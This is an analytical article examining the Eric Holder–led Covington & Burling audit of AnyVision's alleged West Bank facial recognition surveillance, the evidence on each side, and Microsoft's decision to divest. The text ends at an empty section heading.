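# The Eric Holder and Covington & Burling audit of AnyVision, 2019–2020

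## What was AnyVision accused of, and what had it promised Microsoft?

In November 2019 Microsoft hired Eric Holder, US Attorney General under Barack Obama, to audit AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Holder led a team from the law firm Covington & Burling that investigated whether AnyVision's software powered a secret military programme that watched Palestinians across the West Bank. On 27 March 2020 Microsoft and AnyVision announced in M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) that Covington "could not substantiate a breach" of a pledge AnyVision had given Microsoft, but that Microsoft would still sell its shares.

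AnyVision, later renamed Oosto, launched in 2015. *Why did Microsoft fund an Israeli firm that surveils West Bank Palestinians?*, Olivia Solon's October 2019 investigation for NBC News, described the company's close ties to the Israeli security services. Its president, Amir Kain, had run the Defence Ministry's security department, and Tamir Pardo, a former head of the Mossad, advised it. Much of its business was with casinos, stadiums and shops, and its chief executive, Eylon Etshtein, said more than 95 percent of its revenue came from end customers outside Israel.

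### What the software did

AnyVision's main product, Better Tomorrow, identified people and objects in live video from any camera, whether a security camera or a phone, and followed targets from one feed to the next. The company advertised that the software could pick several suspects out of a large crowd. It called the system "non-voluntary" because it could detect people who had never enrolled.

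A lawsuit that AnyVision lost in 2017 gives some idea of how its software worked. The company had sued Israel's Sports Betting Board to have facial recognition included in a tender for stadium cameras. The board objected that this would require a biometric database, which Israeli law did not allow it to create. AnyVision answered that it needed only a picture of the suspect, from which the software made a "non-biometric mathematic model". The board said this made no difference because the software would still compare faces on camera with a stored set. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported the dispute in an article that AURDIP, a French association of academics, reposted as *Israeli Face-recognition Startup Used in East Jerusalem, NBC Investigation Finds*.

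Etshtein presented the design as a gain for privacy. In 2018, according to the Israeli technology site NoCamels, he said that the system blurred every face except those of "persons of interest". The protection depends on how many people the customer lists. The Harvard researcher Yael Berda, whom Solon interviewed, estimated in 2007 that Israel had a list of about 200,000 potential terrorists in the West Bank it wanted to monitor, roughly a fifth of the male population.

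The gates at the crossings into Israel do a much narrower job than Better Tomorrow. WLRN's *Face Recognition Lets Palestinians Cross Israeli Checkposts Fast, But Raises Concerns*, an NPR report from August 2019, describes the procedure. Palestinians who want a permit first go to an Israeli military office, where staff photograph and fingerprint them. At the crossing, permit holders put an electronic card on a sensor and look into a camera, and the gate opens if the software matches their face to the photograph on file. Engineers call this one-to-one verification, which checks whether the person is the cardholder. Better Tomorrow does one-to-many identification, which checks every passing face against a list of people, and passers-by may not know that a camera is there.

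The difference matters because Microsoft had singled out the second use as the dangerous one. Its president, Brad Smith, warned in Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, a December 2018 blog post, that a government with enough cameras and computing power could keep specific people under continuous surveillance and "follow anyone anywhere". The two uses can still share data. COGAT, the Israeli defence body for civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, confirmed the face recognition at the Qalandiya crossing in The Times of Israel's *Israel invests in high-tech upgrades at West Bank crossings*, but would not say whether anyone used the data elsewhere.

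### The June 2019 investment

On 18 June 2019 AnyVision announced that it had closed a $74 million funding round, with Microsoft's venture capital arm, M12, among the new investors. Some later accounts, including Windows Central's *Microsoft hires former US Attorney General to audit AnyVision*, wrongly attribute the full $74 million to M12. The figure is the total for AnyVision's Series A (its first major round of venture funding), which it raised over about a year. *Microsoft, DFJ Growth Back Tel Aviv-Based Computer Vision Startup AnyVision* (Orbach, 2019) reports that the round, led by the German firm Bosch, had reached $28 million by July 2018 and $43 million by January 2019.

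M12, DFJ Growth and OG Technology Partners invested the remaining $31 million in June, according to NoCamels' *Facial Recognition Tech Startup AnyVision Closes $74M Funding Round* (2019). The original announcement, which Oosto keeps on its website, lists seven investors but not how much each invested, so Microsoft's share of the $31 million is undisclosed. The Israeli business newspaper TheMarker reported that the company was valued at an estimated $500 million, in an article AURDIP reposted as *This Israeli Face-recognition Startup Is Secretly Tracking Palestinians*. At that valuation, the whole $31 million would have bought about 6 percent of the company.

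The deal came with ethical conditions. AnyVision had its press release ready a month earlier but held it back, and its founders spent a few weeks making sure their policies met Microsoft's standards, according to The Star's *Surveillance startup wins Microsoft backing as a ‘tool for good’* (2019). In August, M12 confirmed in *Response from Microsoft* (2019) that AnyVision had agreed to comply with Microsoft's facial recognition principles as part of the investment.

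Microsoft (2018) had published six of these, each beginning "We will":

1. Fairness: strive to treat all people fairly.
2. Transparency: document what the technology can and cannot do.
3. Accountability: help customers keep an appropriate level of human control over uses with serious consequences for people.
4. Non-discrimination: forbid unlawful discrimination in the terms of service.
5. Notice and consent: encourage private sector customers to tell people about the technology and get their consent.
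6. Lawful surveillance: argue for safeguards for democratic freedoms where police use the technology, and refuse to deploy it "in scenarios that we believe will put these freedoms at risk".

(These are not Microsoft's general principles for artificial intelligence, although some press accounts mixed up the two lists.)

Microsoft wrote the six principles for itself, and they are awkward to apply to another company. The fifth covers private sector customers, so it does not apply to an army. The sixth is the closest to the West Bank allegations, but it concerns "law enforcement surveillance scenarios", which may not include a military occupation. It also depends on what "we believe", and it is unclear whose belief counted once AnyVision adopted it. Microsoft declined to tell Solon exactly how it defined the principles or how it had checked AnyVision's compliance before investing, but a spokesman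 said that mass surveillance of the kind alleged would violate them.

The audit's stated standard was a different document, the Microsoft Global Finance Portfolio Company Pledge on Facial Recognition. FindBiometrics' *Microsoft divests AnyVision following audit into alleged mass surveillance program* reports that Microsoft asked AnyVision to sign the pledge before the deal was final, and treats a mass surveillance programme as a breach of it. The pledge's text does not seem to be public. The companies named it in their joint statement without quoting it, and no copy has turned up elsewhere. It may repeat the six principles word for word or be narrower.

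Microsoft also had a right to audit AnyVision, though it is less clear when it got that right. In August 2019 M12 told NPR that AnyVision's commitment was "backed-up by verification mechanisms which we are discussing with them", as WLRN reported. By late October Microsoft was telling Solon that it had secured audit rights and was going ahead with a third-party audit. The June contract may have contained the right, with only the details left open, or Microsoft may have obtained it after the first press reports.

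### The allegations

TheMarker made the first allegation in July 2019. In the version AURDIP reposted, the paper wrote that it "has learned" of two AnyVision projects for the Israeli army. One was the checkpoint system, and the other was a "much more confidential" project that used cameras deep inside the West Bank to spot and monitor potential Palestinian assailants. TheMarker did not describe its sources for the second project. The often-repeated figure of 27 crossings comes from a February 2019 army statement about upgrading the crossings, and the passage TheMarker quoted does not mention AnyVision.

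AnyVision was not the only company with this sort of technology. WLRN noted that the chief executive of another Israeli firm, TSG, had told a defence news site about a system it built for the Defence Ministry. The system searched footage from West Bank roads for particular cars, and TSG had added face recognition to it. So evidence that the army used face recognition on cameras inside the West Bank would not by itself show whose software it was.

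Forbes covered the story in August, focusing mostly on Microsoft. According to Haaretz's account in AURDIP's *Human Rights Groups Slam Microsoft for Investing in Israeli Face-recognition Company*, Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told Forbes that Microsoft should look hard at the risks of investing in a company that supplied "an occupying power". Forbes also reported sales in Russia and Hong Kong and an installation at Moscow's Domodedovo Airport. Etshtein had told TheMarker weeks earlier that he did not sell in Russia. AnyVision later told NBC News that it had ended all activity at the airport, and it told NPR that nobody used its technology in Hong Kong. The reports and statements about Russia and Hong Kong do not bear directly on the West Bank, but they are a reason to read the company's general assurances with some care.

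The most detailed version came from NBC News in late October, and it rests on several kinds of evidence that carry quite different weight.

The accusation rests mainly on five unnamed sources "familiar with the matter", who told Solon that AnyVision's technology powered a secret military surveillance project throughout the West Bank. She did not say what positions they held or how they knew. Only one gave the project's nickname, "Google Ayosh", in which "Ayosh" means the occupied territories and "Google" refers to the ability to search for people. (A Google spokesman said the company had no part in the project.) Haaretz wrote that NBC had confirmed TheMarker's findings. Five sources are much stronger support than a report that describes none, but NBC was building on TheMarker's reporting, and readers cannot tell whether some of the same people spoke to both.

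Solon also reported that AnyVision won the Israel Defense Prize in 2018 for the surveillance project. The Defence Ministry's public account of the awards, in Ynetnews' *Israel Defense Prize awarded to tunnel discovery project*, includes a project that had helped to foil hundreds of terror attacks. The ministry praised the project's achievements in "big data" and did not mention faces or cameras. The published list of winners includes military intelligence units and a division of Israel Aerospace Industries, but not AnyVision.

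NBC's explanation was that the project was classified. Solon reported that NBC had seen a photograph of the team accepting the prize, with a framed certificate that commended AnyVision for its "direct contribution to the prevention of terror attacks". This is probably the strongest evidence in the report, since it does not depend on anyone's memory or motives. It is also hard to attribute the prize to the checkpoint system, because the new gates only began to appear in late 2018. But AnyVision could have helped prevent attacks in many ways, such as by analysing recorded footage, and the wording NBC quoted does not show that live face recognition was used across the West Bank.

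NBC obtained a demonstration video of what purported to be live feeds of people, including women and children, walking through Jerusalem. Haaretz identified the area as the Old City's Damascus Gate. NBC also reported that Israeli police had used the technology to track suspects in East Jerusalem, but the police told Haaretz, in the article that AURDIP reposted, that they had no facial recognition system there. AnyVision said only that the video did not reflect an "ongoing customer relationship", which does not rule out a past one. At most, the video shows Better Tomorrow doing in a real Palestinian neighbourhood what the sources said it did in the West Bank.

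Several former employees also spoke to NBC, anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. One saw "no evidence that ethical considerations drove any business decisions"; another said that executives had presented the Israeli government as the proof of concept for everything they sold abroad. All of them had grievances, having left partly over broken promises about bonuses and other pay. The remarks Solon quoted are about the company's character, so they make it more believable that AnyVision would take on such a project but are weak evidence that it did.

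### AnyVision's answers

When TheMarker put it to Etshtein that the West Bank is not governed democratically and that mass surveillance goes on there, he did not deny it. In this first recorded answer, he called it "a huge dilemma" and said he was not the person to ask. In an August blog post, the company defended face recognition at "border crossings" as similar to its use in airports, and promised an ethics advisory board. A spokesman confirmed to NPR that the post referred to the West Bank crossings. The company would not confirm anything about the second project.

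AnyVision's answers changed quickly in October. Solon reported that when NBC first approached Etshtein, he denied any knowledge of "Google Ayosh", threatened to sue, disputed that the West Bank was occupied and suggested that a Palestinian activist group was paying the reporter. AnyVision then apologised for the outburst and said that, as a private company, it could not speak on behalf of "any country, company or institution". Days later it was "affirmatively denying" involvement in any project beyond the checkpoints. It also said it had reviewed all its customers against Microsoft's standards and found no violation, but gave no details of the review.

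If the alleged programme existed, a company bound by military secrecy might well retreat to the middle answer, but it might also do so on a lawyer's advice after a bad interview. Only the last answer commits AnyVision to a claim an auditor could test.

AnyVision added a qualifier even to that answer in November, after Microsoft had hired Holder. *Microsoft Announces Probe Into Israeli Facial Recognition Startup’s West Bank Activity* (Kabir, 2019) paraphrases a spokesperson as saying that AnyVision did not operate a system for "permanent" facial recognition in the West Bank outside the checkpoints, and that any statement to the contrary was libel. Read strictly, this does not rule out a temporary system, or software that AnyVision supplied and the army operated, though it may just be loose wording. The spokesperson also said that AnyVision had itself invited Microsoft to examine its work.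 The company's chief commercial officer, Max Constant, said he looked forward to the audit "validating our high standards", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Former U.S. Attorney General to audit AnyVision for possible violations*.

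## How was the audit done, and what did it find?

Microsoft decided on an outside audit before it named an auditor. In late October 2019, a spokesman told Solon that it was "proceeding with a third party audit". Microsoft had also asked AnyVision for a "robust board level review and compliance process", and AnyVision had agreed to both. When the two companies announced the results in March 2020, they mentioned only the audit, so it is unclear what became of the board review.

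Holder's role became public on Friday 15 November 2019, when Solon reported in *Microsoft asks Eric Holder to audit AnyVision over use of facial recognition* (2019) that Microsoft had hired him. Microsoft had given Holder's team its question in October, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup* (2020). An extract from NBC's March 2020 report, reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Microsoft to sell stake in Israeli company AnyVision*, also dates the audit from October.

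The dates are compatible if Microsoft hired Covington in October and the lawyers began work at AnyVision some weeks later. In November, Microsoft still described the work in the future tense, and AnyVision told the technology site GeekWire that it looked forward to "engaging with the team at Covington & Burling LLP". The findings came out on 27 March 2020, 19 weeks after the announcement.

### The team and its question

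Microsoft was the client, and it said that Holder would lead a team of former federal prosecutors at Covington, but not how many. They were outside lawyers, though *Microsoft to sell AnyVision stake*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, calls them Microsoft's "audit committee", which sounds like part of a company's board. Their work was closer to an internal investigation than to a financial audit. In an internal investigation, lawyers interview people, read documents and report to the client, who normally decides how much to publish.

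Holder had previously done similar work inside the companies that hired him. Airbnb hired him in 2016 to help write its anti-discrimination policies, and Uber hired him in 2017 to investigate sexual harassment allegations by a former employee, Susan Fowler. Microsoft instead sent him to audit AnyVision, in which it held only a minority stake. As a private lawyer, Holder could not compel anyone to talk or hand over documents, so he depended on Microsoft's audit rights and AnyVision's cooperation.

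Reporters differed on how broad the audit's question was. According to Solon, Holder was to determine whether AnyVision complied with Microsoft's ethical principles on how facial recognition should be used. Read broadly, that covers all six principles and every customer, including the casinos and stadiums. The Times of Israel's *Microsoft hires ex-AG Holder to audit Israeli face-scanning firm*, which carries the Associated Press text, limits the question to whether AnyVision's applications of the technology complied with the principles "against using facial recognition for mass surveillance". Weiss, in *Microsoft Divests from AnyVision After Audit into Alleged Mass Surveillance Program* (2020), limits it further, to whether the technology was part of a mass surveillance scheme in the West Bank.

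Covington's instructions are not public. The brief may have narrowed during the audit, or reporters may have paraphrased the same brief differently. The published result best fits the narrowest reported version.

In October, before the audit's result was known, Microsoft's spokesman told Solon, "If we discover any violation of our principles, we will end our relationship." Biometric Update reported the same commitment in November. The commitment did not cover what Microsoft would do if the lawyers found no violation or could not tell whether there had been one.

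### What the companies published

Microsoft, the investor, and AnyVision, the company under audit, announced the results in a joint statement, which M12 posted on its website. AnyVision posted the same text, and its successor, Oosto, still has it online as *Ethics Update*. The statement presents Covington's findings in four sentences, and the rest is about Microsoft's decision to sell its stake.

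The fourth of those sentences says that "a complete summary of the findings" appears below it. iTnews' *Microsoft to divest AnyVision stake, end face recognition investing*, based on a Reuters report, confirms that a copy of the findings was on M12's site at the time. M12's page now has only the words "AnyVision Audit" at that point, which may once have been a link or an embedded file. Oosto's copy has no summary there and continues with the sale. The account below is therefore reconstructed from news outlets that quoted or paraphrased the published summary in March 2020, and it may be missing passages that none of them used.

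The full report, if one exists, has never been published. Covington may have given Microsoft a long written account, a set of slides or an oral briefing.

### The methods

In November a Microsoft spokesman promised that the lawyers would review documents and conduct "on the ground interviews with Anyvision employees and others". Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial biometrics not powering mass surveillance in West Bank* gives the fullest list of what they did: interviews with AnyVision employees and third parties, a review of company records and technical specifications, product demonstrations and a visit to AnyVision's facilities. O'Brien adds that the records included accounts and that the facilities were in Holon, just south of Tel Aviv. Globes mentions "visits" rather than a single visit.

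None of these outlets describes what any step turned up, but it is possible to work out what each could have revealed.

Employees were the people most likely to know whether AnyVision had supplied software for cameras across the West Bank. If it had, some of its engineers would probably have installed, adapted or fixed it. Interviews would also have let the lawyers check employees' accounts against each other. But AnyVision had told staff not to talk publicly about its Israel Defense Prize, Solon reported, and an employee bound by Israeli secrecy law might have been unable to tell an American lawyer about a classified project, even if AnyVision's managers had allowed it. Former employees had also signed non-disclosure agreements with AnyVision, which the company could have waived for the audit. It is not known whether it did, or whether Covington spoke to any former employees.

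The value of the third-party interviews depends on who was interviewed. A Defence Ministry official with access to the programme could have settled the matter, if free to speak. A reseller might have known which Israeli agencies had bought the software. A casino in the United States could not have provided useful information about the West Bank.

The accounting records are probably the best of the reported sources, because bookkeepers make them for other reasons and they are hard to rewrite afterwards. If, as Etshtein said, almost all revenue came from outside Israel, the lawyers had fairly little Israeli revenue to check for signs of a military customer. But some of that revenue may have been payment for the checkpoint system, and Covington would have needed contracts or invoices that described the work to separate the two projects. Software sold through a defence contractor might appear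 only under the contractor's name, and a free trial might not appear at all.

Technical specifications could have shown whether the software at the gates only matched a cardholder to a photograph or could also search a crowd for people on a list, but not where the army was running it. Installation or licence records would have been more useful for that. According to Solon, AnyVision claimed its technology was on more than 115,000 cameras. A list of those cameras by customer would have been an obvious request, but no outlet reports that Covington asked for one.

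The product demonstrations were probably the least informative step. Globes describes them as a presentation by the company, which suggests that AnyVision chose what to show. AnyVision advertised that Better Tomorrow could follow a person from camera to camera, so nobody disputed that. It was more useful to ask where the footage came from, given the Jerusalem video that NBC had obtained.

The visit to Holon, which is inside Israel, would have let the lawyers question people in person and perhaps look at the systems engineers used to support customers. None of the outlets mentions a visit to a checkpoint, a military site or anywhere else in the West Bank. Apart from the third-party interviews, every source on the list was AnyVision's own staff, records, products or premises.

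A good deal about the work is not public:

- how many people the lawyers interviewed, and how senior they were
- who the third parties were
- whether anyone from the Israeli military spoke to Covington (the army had declined to comment to NBC on "Google Ayosh")
- whether the lawyers heard any of NBC's five sources, whom they could not have identified from the article alone
- whether they asked to see the prize certificate that NBC had seen in a photograph

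The prize matters most here because AnyVision had the certificate and could have shown it to the lawyers or explained why it could not. The passages that the press quoted from the published summary do not mention the prize.

### The findings

Covington's findings had three parts.

The most straightforward finding was about the checkpoint system. Lazaroff's Jerusalem Post article, *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial recognition firm AnyVision*, has the longest quotations from the summary. According to the summary, AnyVision's technology is in use at the crossings, "as acknowledged by AnyVision in response to media inquiries and confirmed to Microsoft". iTnews presents this as the law firm's finding, but the wording may mean only that AnyVision had told Microsoft what it had already told reporters.

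Covington concluded that the available evidence "demonstrates" that AnyVision's software "has not previously and does not currently power" any programme of mass surveillance in the West Bank. The finding covers the past as well as the present, so it also excludes a project that AnyVision had supplied and then dropped before the audit. AnyVision's denial to NBC in October, which Solon quoted in November, covered only the present, but it applied to surveillance of any kind, and to Gaza as well as the West Bank. Covington's finding is about "mass surveillance", a term that none of the quoted passages defines.

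These seem to be Covington's own words. O'Brien attributes them to a statement from the firm, and both he and Lazaroff quote the verb in the present tense. M12's version of the joint statement uses "demonstrated" instead. The companies apparently took the sentence from the summary and changed the tense.

Finally, the companies wrote that "as such," Covington "could not substantiate a breach" of the pledge. "As such" means that this conclusion follows from the finding on the alleged programme. Covington found no mass surveillance programme, so it had no proven breach. This also implies that Covington did not count the checkpoint system as a breach, though no outlet quotes any reasoning on that point.

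The first conclusion is stronger because it rules out the alleged conduct, while the second means only that Covington could not prove a breach of the pledge. Ruling out the conduct would normally support the firmer conclusion that AnyVision had kept the pledge. Covington may have been cautious because the pledge covered more than the alleged programme, or because of gaps in the evidence.

Much of the press coverage left out this caution. Weiss wrote that the team had concluded that AnyVision "had not violated its facial recognition pledge". Globes reported that the team found no breach of Microsoft's ethical principles, and O'Brien also wrote of principles, although the companies' statement mentions only the pledge. Lazaroff took the result to mean that Microsoft's investment did not breach company policy, which is a separate question from whether AnyVision complied with the pledge or the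 principles.

According to Windows Central's *Microsoft pulls out of AnyVision investment following surveillance controversy*, Covington also noted that "legal restrictions on the disclosure of sensitive information" had limited its work "in certain respects". Globes reports the same limit in different words. Neither outlet reports that Covington named the laws, the people who withheld information, or the subjects the lawyers could not examine. The restrictions could have been Israeli rules on classified defence work, which would bear directly on the allegation. They could also have been privacy rules or confidentiality clauses in contracts with unrelated customers, which would matter much less.

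The phrase "available evidence" in the joint statement suggests such a limit, but the companies did not explain it there. The caveat itself appeared only in the summary and a few articles, not in O'Brien's Associated Press report or the Reuters text on iTnews.

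## How far can the finding be trusted?

One reason to believe Covington is that it had better access than a reporter. Microsoft had a contractual right to audit AnyVision, so the company could not ignore the lawyers' questions as it could a reporter's. Holder's team of former federal prosecutors had experience checking what people say against documents, and they had AnyVision's accounts and technical specifications to check against. Solon had a demonstration video, a photograph of the prize certificate and a leaked sales presentation, with a slide on how the software could track people across a city. Her evidence shows what AnyVision could do and that it won an award, but not where the army ran its software.

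Covington also took a risk by making a flat statement about both the past and the present, which a leaked contract or an engineer speaking on the record could have disproved. And it disclosed that the law had limited its review, which a firm writing a whitewash would have had good reason to leave out.

NBC's five sources could also have been honestly mistaken. One former employee told Solon that AnyVision had some of the "fake it until you make it" habit of start-ups, and that its definition of the truth was "quite a bit more flexible than mine". If managers exaggerated their military work to staff and customers, the sources could have described a project that was smaller than they thought or never got past a trial. But this habit also weakens the audit, which relied heavily on AnyVision's own people and records. Another former employee suggested that the company may have misled investors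 like Microsoft.

### Secret evidence

According to NBC, the alleged programme was classified, so the best evidence of it would have been the hardest for Covington to get. Within days, the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that had campaigned for Microsoft to sell its stake, wrote in *Microsoft divests from the Israeli occupation* that Holder's firm had admitted it could not review the "sensitive information" needed to confirm or deny the reports.

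AFSC's claim goes further than the passage Windows Central quoted, in which Covington said only that legal restrictions had limited its review "in certain respects". AFSC may have drawn on other parts of the published summary, which was then online, or assumed that the restrictions concerned the alleged programme.

Other writers disagreed about what Covington had concluded. Biometric Update reported that the audit had found the media reports "were not true". Barrows-Friedman (2020), in *Microsoft divests from Israeli surveillance firm*, wrote that the firm "could not confirm" mass surveillance inside the West Bank. The first claim requires evidence that is hard to reconcile with the surveillance having happened, such as a complete record of every installation. The second requires only a search that found nothing, and how much it tells us depends on how likely that search was to find evidence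 if there was any.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 companies face the same accusation and 500 of them did supply a secret programme. Lawyers who cannot see classified material audit all 1,000. They miss 60 percent of the real programmes, so they find nothing at 300 of the guilty companies. They also find nothing at 490 of the 500 innocent companies, because only 10 have projects that look suspicious. Of the 790 companies where the lawyers find nothing, 300, or about 38 percent, are guilty.

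Now suppose the lawyers have full access and miss a real programme only 10 percent of the time. They find nothing at 50 guilty companies and at the same 490 innocent ones, so about 9 percent of the companies that pass are guilty.

In general, if *p* is the probability of a programme before the audit and *m* is the chance of missing a real one, the probability after the lawyers find nothing is *pm* / (*pm* + 0.98(1 − *p*)). The starting point matters a lot too. Someone who found NBC's reporting convincing might start at 80 percent:

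| Before the audit | After a restricted review finds nothing | After a full review finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 9% |
| 80% | 71% | 29% |

So even a restricted audit is some evidence in AnyVision's favour, but "demonstrates" is too strong a word for a drop from 50 percent to 38 percent.

Nobody outside the audit knows how likely it was to miss evidence supporting NBC's report. The chance may have been high, because a legal ban on discussing army projects would have hidden the very documents that would exist if NBC was right.

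On the other hand, a former prosecutor is likely to notice traces of secret work, such as an engineer who says he cannot discuss what he did in 2018 or a large payment with no description in the accounts. The example also treats the audit purely as a search that found nothing. If Covington had stronger evidence, such as a full list of AnyVision's installations, the word "demonstrates" could be fair.

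### What outsiders cannot check

Microsoft and AnyVision released a summary of the findings. Outsiders therefore have Covington's conclusions and a list of its methods, but they cannot check:

- what Covington meant by "mass surveillance"
- what the pledge required of AnyVision
- which subjects the legal restrictions put off limits
- whether any evidence pointed the other way, and why the lawyers discounted it
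- whether Microsoft or AnyVision edited the summary before its release

The definition of mass surveillance could change the result. TheMarker had described cameras that the army used to spot potential assailants. A lawyer might call that targeted surveillance, because the army is looking for particular people. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) counts any one-to-many identification as mass surveillance technology, because the software has to scan everyone to find the people it is looking for. But Covington's denial refers to the programme "alleged in media reports", which ties it to what TheMarker and NBC described. Covington would struggle to defend that denial if it had found the reported cameras and merely disagreed about what to call them.

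Companies often have ordinary reasons to withhold a law firm's report. In the United States, a client that publishes its lawyer's confidential advice can lose the legal privilege that protects that advice in later lawsuits. Lawyers may have promised confidentiality to the people they interviewed, and customers' contracts may forbid disclosure. If classified work is involved, publication may be a crime. The joint statement on M12's site does not give these or any other reasons. These would be good reasons to withhold interview notes and customers' names, but much weaker reasons to withhold a definition or the text of a pledge that Microsoft wrote for its own portfolio companies.

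The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, in a passage that Amnesty International quotes, call for companies to give "a measure of transparency and accountability" to the people their business may affect. The summary of the audit arguably meets that standard, but it gave Palestinians in the West Bank very little they could check.

### The question the audit asked

Most of the campaigners quoted by Mondoweiss and Barrows-Friedman celebrated the sale and did not discuss the audit. AFSC called the audit "a sham", mainly because of where the checkpoints are. Covington had described "border crossing checkpoints between Israel and the West Bank". AFSC replied that the checkpoints stand inside occupied territory, under military law, and do not mark a border between two nations. It added that they belong to a system of movement restrictions that the International Court of Justice had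 called "contrary to international law". Amnesty International reads the court's 2004 advisory opinion in much the same way.

This is a good objection to the phrase "border crossing" and to reading the audit as approval of the checkpoint system. But it is not evidence about the alleged programme, because a checkpoint's legal status doesn't show whether AnyVision's software ran on cameras elsewhere. "Sham" suggests a fake investigation, while AFSC's argument about the map supports a milder charge, that Microsoft asked too narrow a question.

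Covington could also reply that a gate that compares a face with the photograph on file is not mass surveillance, wherever the gate is. Even Amnesty International excluded this kind of one-to-one matching from its own report, giving airport passport checks as an example. But AnyVision's gates may have done more than that. In an August 2019 blog post that Solon quoted, the company said the technology helped "detect and deter persons who have committed unlawful activities". It may have meant only people without a valid permit, or it may have meant that the system checked faces against a list.

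The narrow question also left out consent. Palestinians who work in Israel have to go through the gates, while Solon reported that Israelis drive through separate checkpoints without this screening. Requiring Palestinians to use the gates bears on Microsoft's principle of notice and consent, although Microsoft wrote that principle for private sector customers. Treating them differently from Israelis bears on its principles of fairness and non-discrimination. Shankar Narayan of the American Civil Liberties Union told Solon it was hard to see how using face recognition on "a captive population" could comply with Microsoft's principles. The Washington Post (2021) compared the gates to the checks that foreigners must pass at American airports. Both are compulsory, but they have little else in common, since most of those foreigners chose to travel and do not live under US military rule. No outlet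 quotes Covington on either consent or unequal treatment.

The finding may also leave out East Jerusalem. NBC reported that Israeli police had used AnyVision's software there, though the police told Haaretz that they had no facial recognition system in the area. Covington's finding covers "the West Bank". Amnesty International counts East Jerusalem as part of the West Bank, but Israel annexed it and polices it under civil law. If the lawyers followed Israeli usage, their finding did not cover police work in East Jerusalem. Amnesty reports that Mabat 2000, a police camera network in the Old City, was upgraded in 2018 to support facial recognition. This is hard to reconcile with what the police told Haaretz, though it does not show whose software they used.

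An auditor can fairly say it answered the question its client asked. But Microsoft had told NBC it would act on "any violation of our principles", so the public had reason to expect a broader answer.

### Who chose the auditor

Microsoft chose and hired the auditor, then announced the result jointly with AnyVision. AFSC called this an "internal audit". Covington, an outside law firm, did the work, but the term is a reasonable description of who controlled it.

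Microsoft had an obvious interest in a finding of no breach, because a breach would have raised questions about how it had vetted AnyVision before investing. Covington may have wanted more work from Microsoft, a large client, and Microsoft hired the firm again in 2025.

None of this shows that the lawyers softened anything, and some incentives favored a rigorous audit. Covington worked for the investor, not AnyVision, and an investor has good reason to find out whether a company has lied to it. Microsoft had also publicly promised to withdraw if it found a violation, so a bad result would have given it a simple way to end the investment. Holder had his own reputation to protect. The joint announcement looks bad, but it came after the work was over, and O'Brien attributes the key sentence to a statement from Covington.

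The objection about independence is therefore mostly a reason to want more detail. If outsiders could read the evidence, it would matter much less who paid for the audit. With only a summary, they have to rely on the judgement of a firm Microsoft chose, about a company Microsoft partly owned.

### Later evidence from the West Bank

Reporters and researchers have since learned much more about military facial recognition in the West Bank. The Washington Post reported in November 2021 that the army had rolled out a large surveillance effort over the previous two years. Soldiers photographed Palestinians with a phone app called Blue Wolf, which searched a database for a match. The screen then flashed yellow, red or green, meaning that the soldier should detain the person, arrest them or let them pass. Units competed to take the most photographs for prizes such as a night off, and one former soldier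 said his unit had to collect at least 1,500 in a week. In Hebron, cameras at checkpoints helped soldiers identify people before they showed an identity card.

The evidence for this is better than NBC's evidence for "Google Ayosh". Two former soldiers spoke to the Post, and they and four others gave accounts to Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli army veterans who oppose the occupation. These soldiers were anonymous too, but the Post explained how several of them knew what they described. It also obtained a screenshot of the app, and the army had mentioned Blue Wolf in a recruitment brochure.

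Blue Wolf sounds a little like "Google Ayosh", since both let soldiers search for people. But AnyVision won its prize in 2018, before the rollout the Post reported, and NBC's sources described a project already running by October 2019. Blue Wolf could have grown out of an earlier project, but the Post does not report that it did.

Amnesty International described a third system, Red Wolf, after visiting Hebron and East Jerusalem in 2022. It interviewed 21 people, seven of them in Hebron, and used soldiers' testimony from Breaking the Silence. According to that testimony, cameras at a checkpoint photograph people as they enter, and software searches existing records for their faces. If it recognises someone who may pass, the soldier sees a green light before the person has shown any document. If it finds no match, the soldier can attach an identity number to the face, and the system learns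 to recognise it. This is one-to-many identification at a checkpoint, so the claim that the technology was only used at checkpoints is less reassuring than it sounded in 2020. *Algorithmic State Violence*, a study based on fieldwork in 2021 and 2022, draws on further interviews with Hebron residents and Israeli military personnel, though it cites Amnesty for its account of Red Wolf.

None of these accounts names AnyVision as the supplier of the Hebron systems. The Washington Post connects the company to the crossings into Israel and repeats the 2019 allegations, but does not link it to Blue Wolf or the Hebron cameras. The Jerusalem Post's *More details published on IDF use of facial recognition in West Bank* mentions AnyVision's checkpoint work after summarising the Blue Wolf story, which could easily lead readers to think the two are linked. Amnesty International wrote that it "cannot say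 with certainty" which companies provide the facial recognition tools. It identified cameras in East Jerusalem made by Hikvision, a Chinese company, and TKH Security, a Dutch one, but one cannot tell from a camera's brand what software analyses the pictures. Amnesty cites AnyVision's product brochures in a footnote to support a general point about what such software is said to do.

The later reporting makes it much easier to believe that the army wanted one-to-many facial recognition inside the West Bank, because the army clearly had some by 2021, but it does little to show that AnyVision supplied it. TSG, the firm behind the road-camera system, or another supplier could have done so, and the army may have built some of the software itself.

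The absence of AnyVision's name also does little to support Covington's finding. A soldier at a turnstile has no particular reason to know who wrote the software, and Amnesty could not establish who supplied it.

Covington's finding covers events only up to March 2020, and Amnesty International's witnesses described encountering Red Wolf in 2022. If AnyVision supplied Red Wolf after the audit, that would not contradict the finding. The older Hebron checkpoints would be a better test. Amnesty cites UN monitors who had recorded six checkpoints there with facial recognition by 2019, when AnyVision was telling NBC that it had no West Bank project beyond the crossings into Israel. If those six checkpoints used AnyVision's software, that denial was false, and Covington either missed the software's use there or did not count it as mass surveillance.

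## Why did Microsoft sell its stake anyway, and what happened when it hired Covington again?

Microsoft had promised to end its investment in AnyVision if it found a violation of its principles. It sold its stake even though Covington could not prove a breach of the pledge. In the joint statement on M12's website, the two companies said they had agreed that a sale was "in the best interest of both enterprises", but they gave a reason only for Microsoft. They said the audit had highlighted how hard it is to be a minority investor in a company that sells sensitive technology, because minority investors don't usually have the oversight or control that Microsoft has over its own technology.

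### What a small shareholder can do

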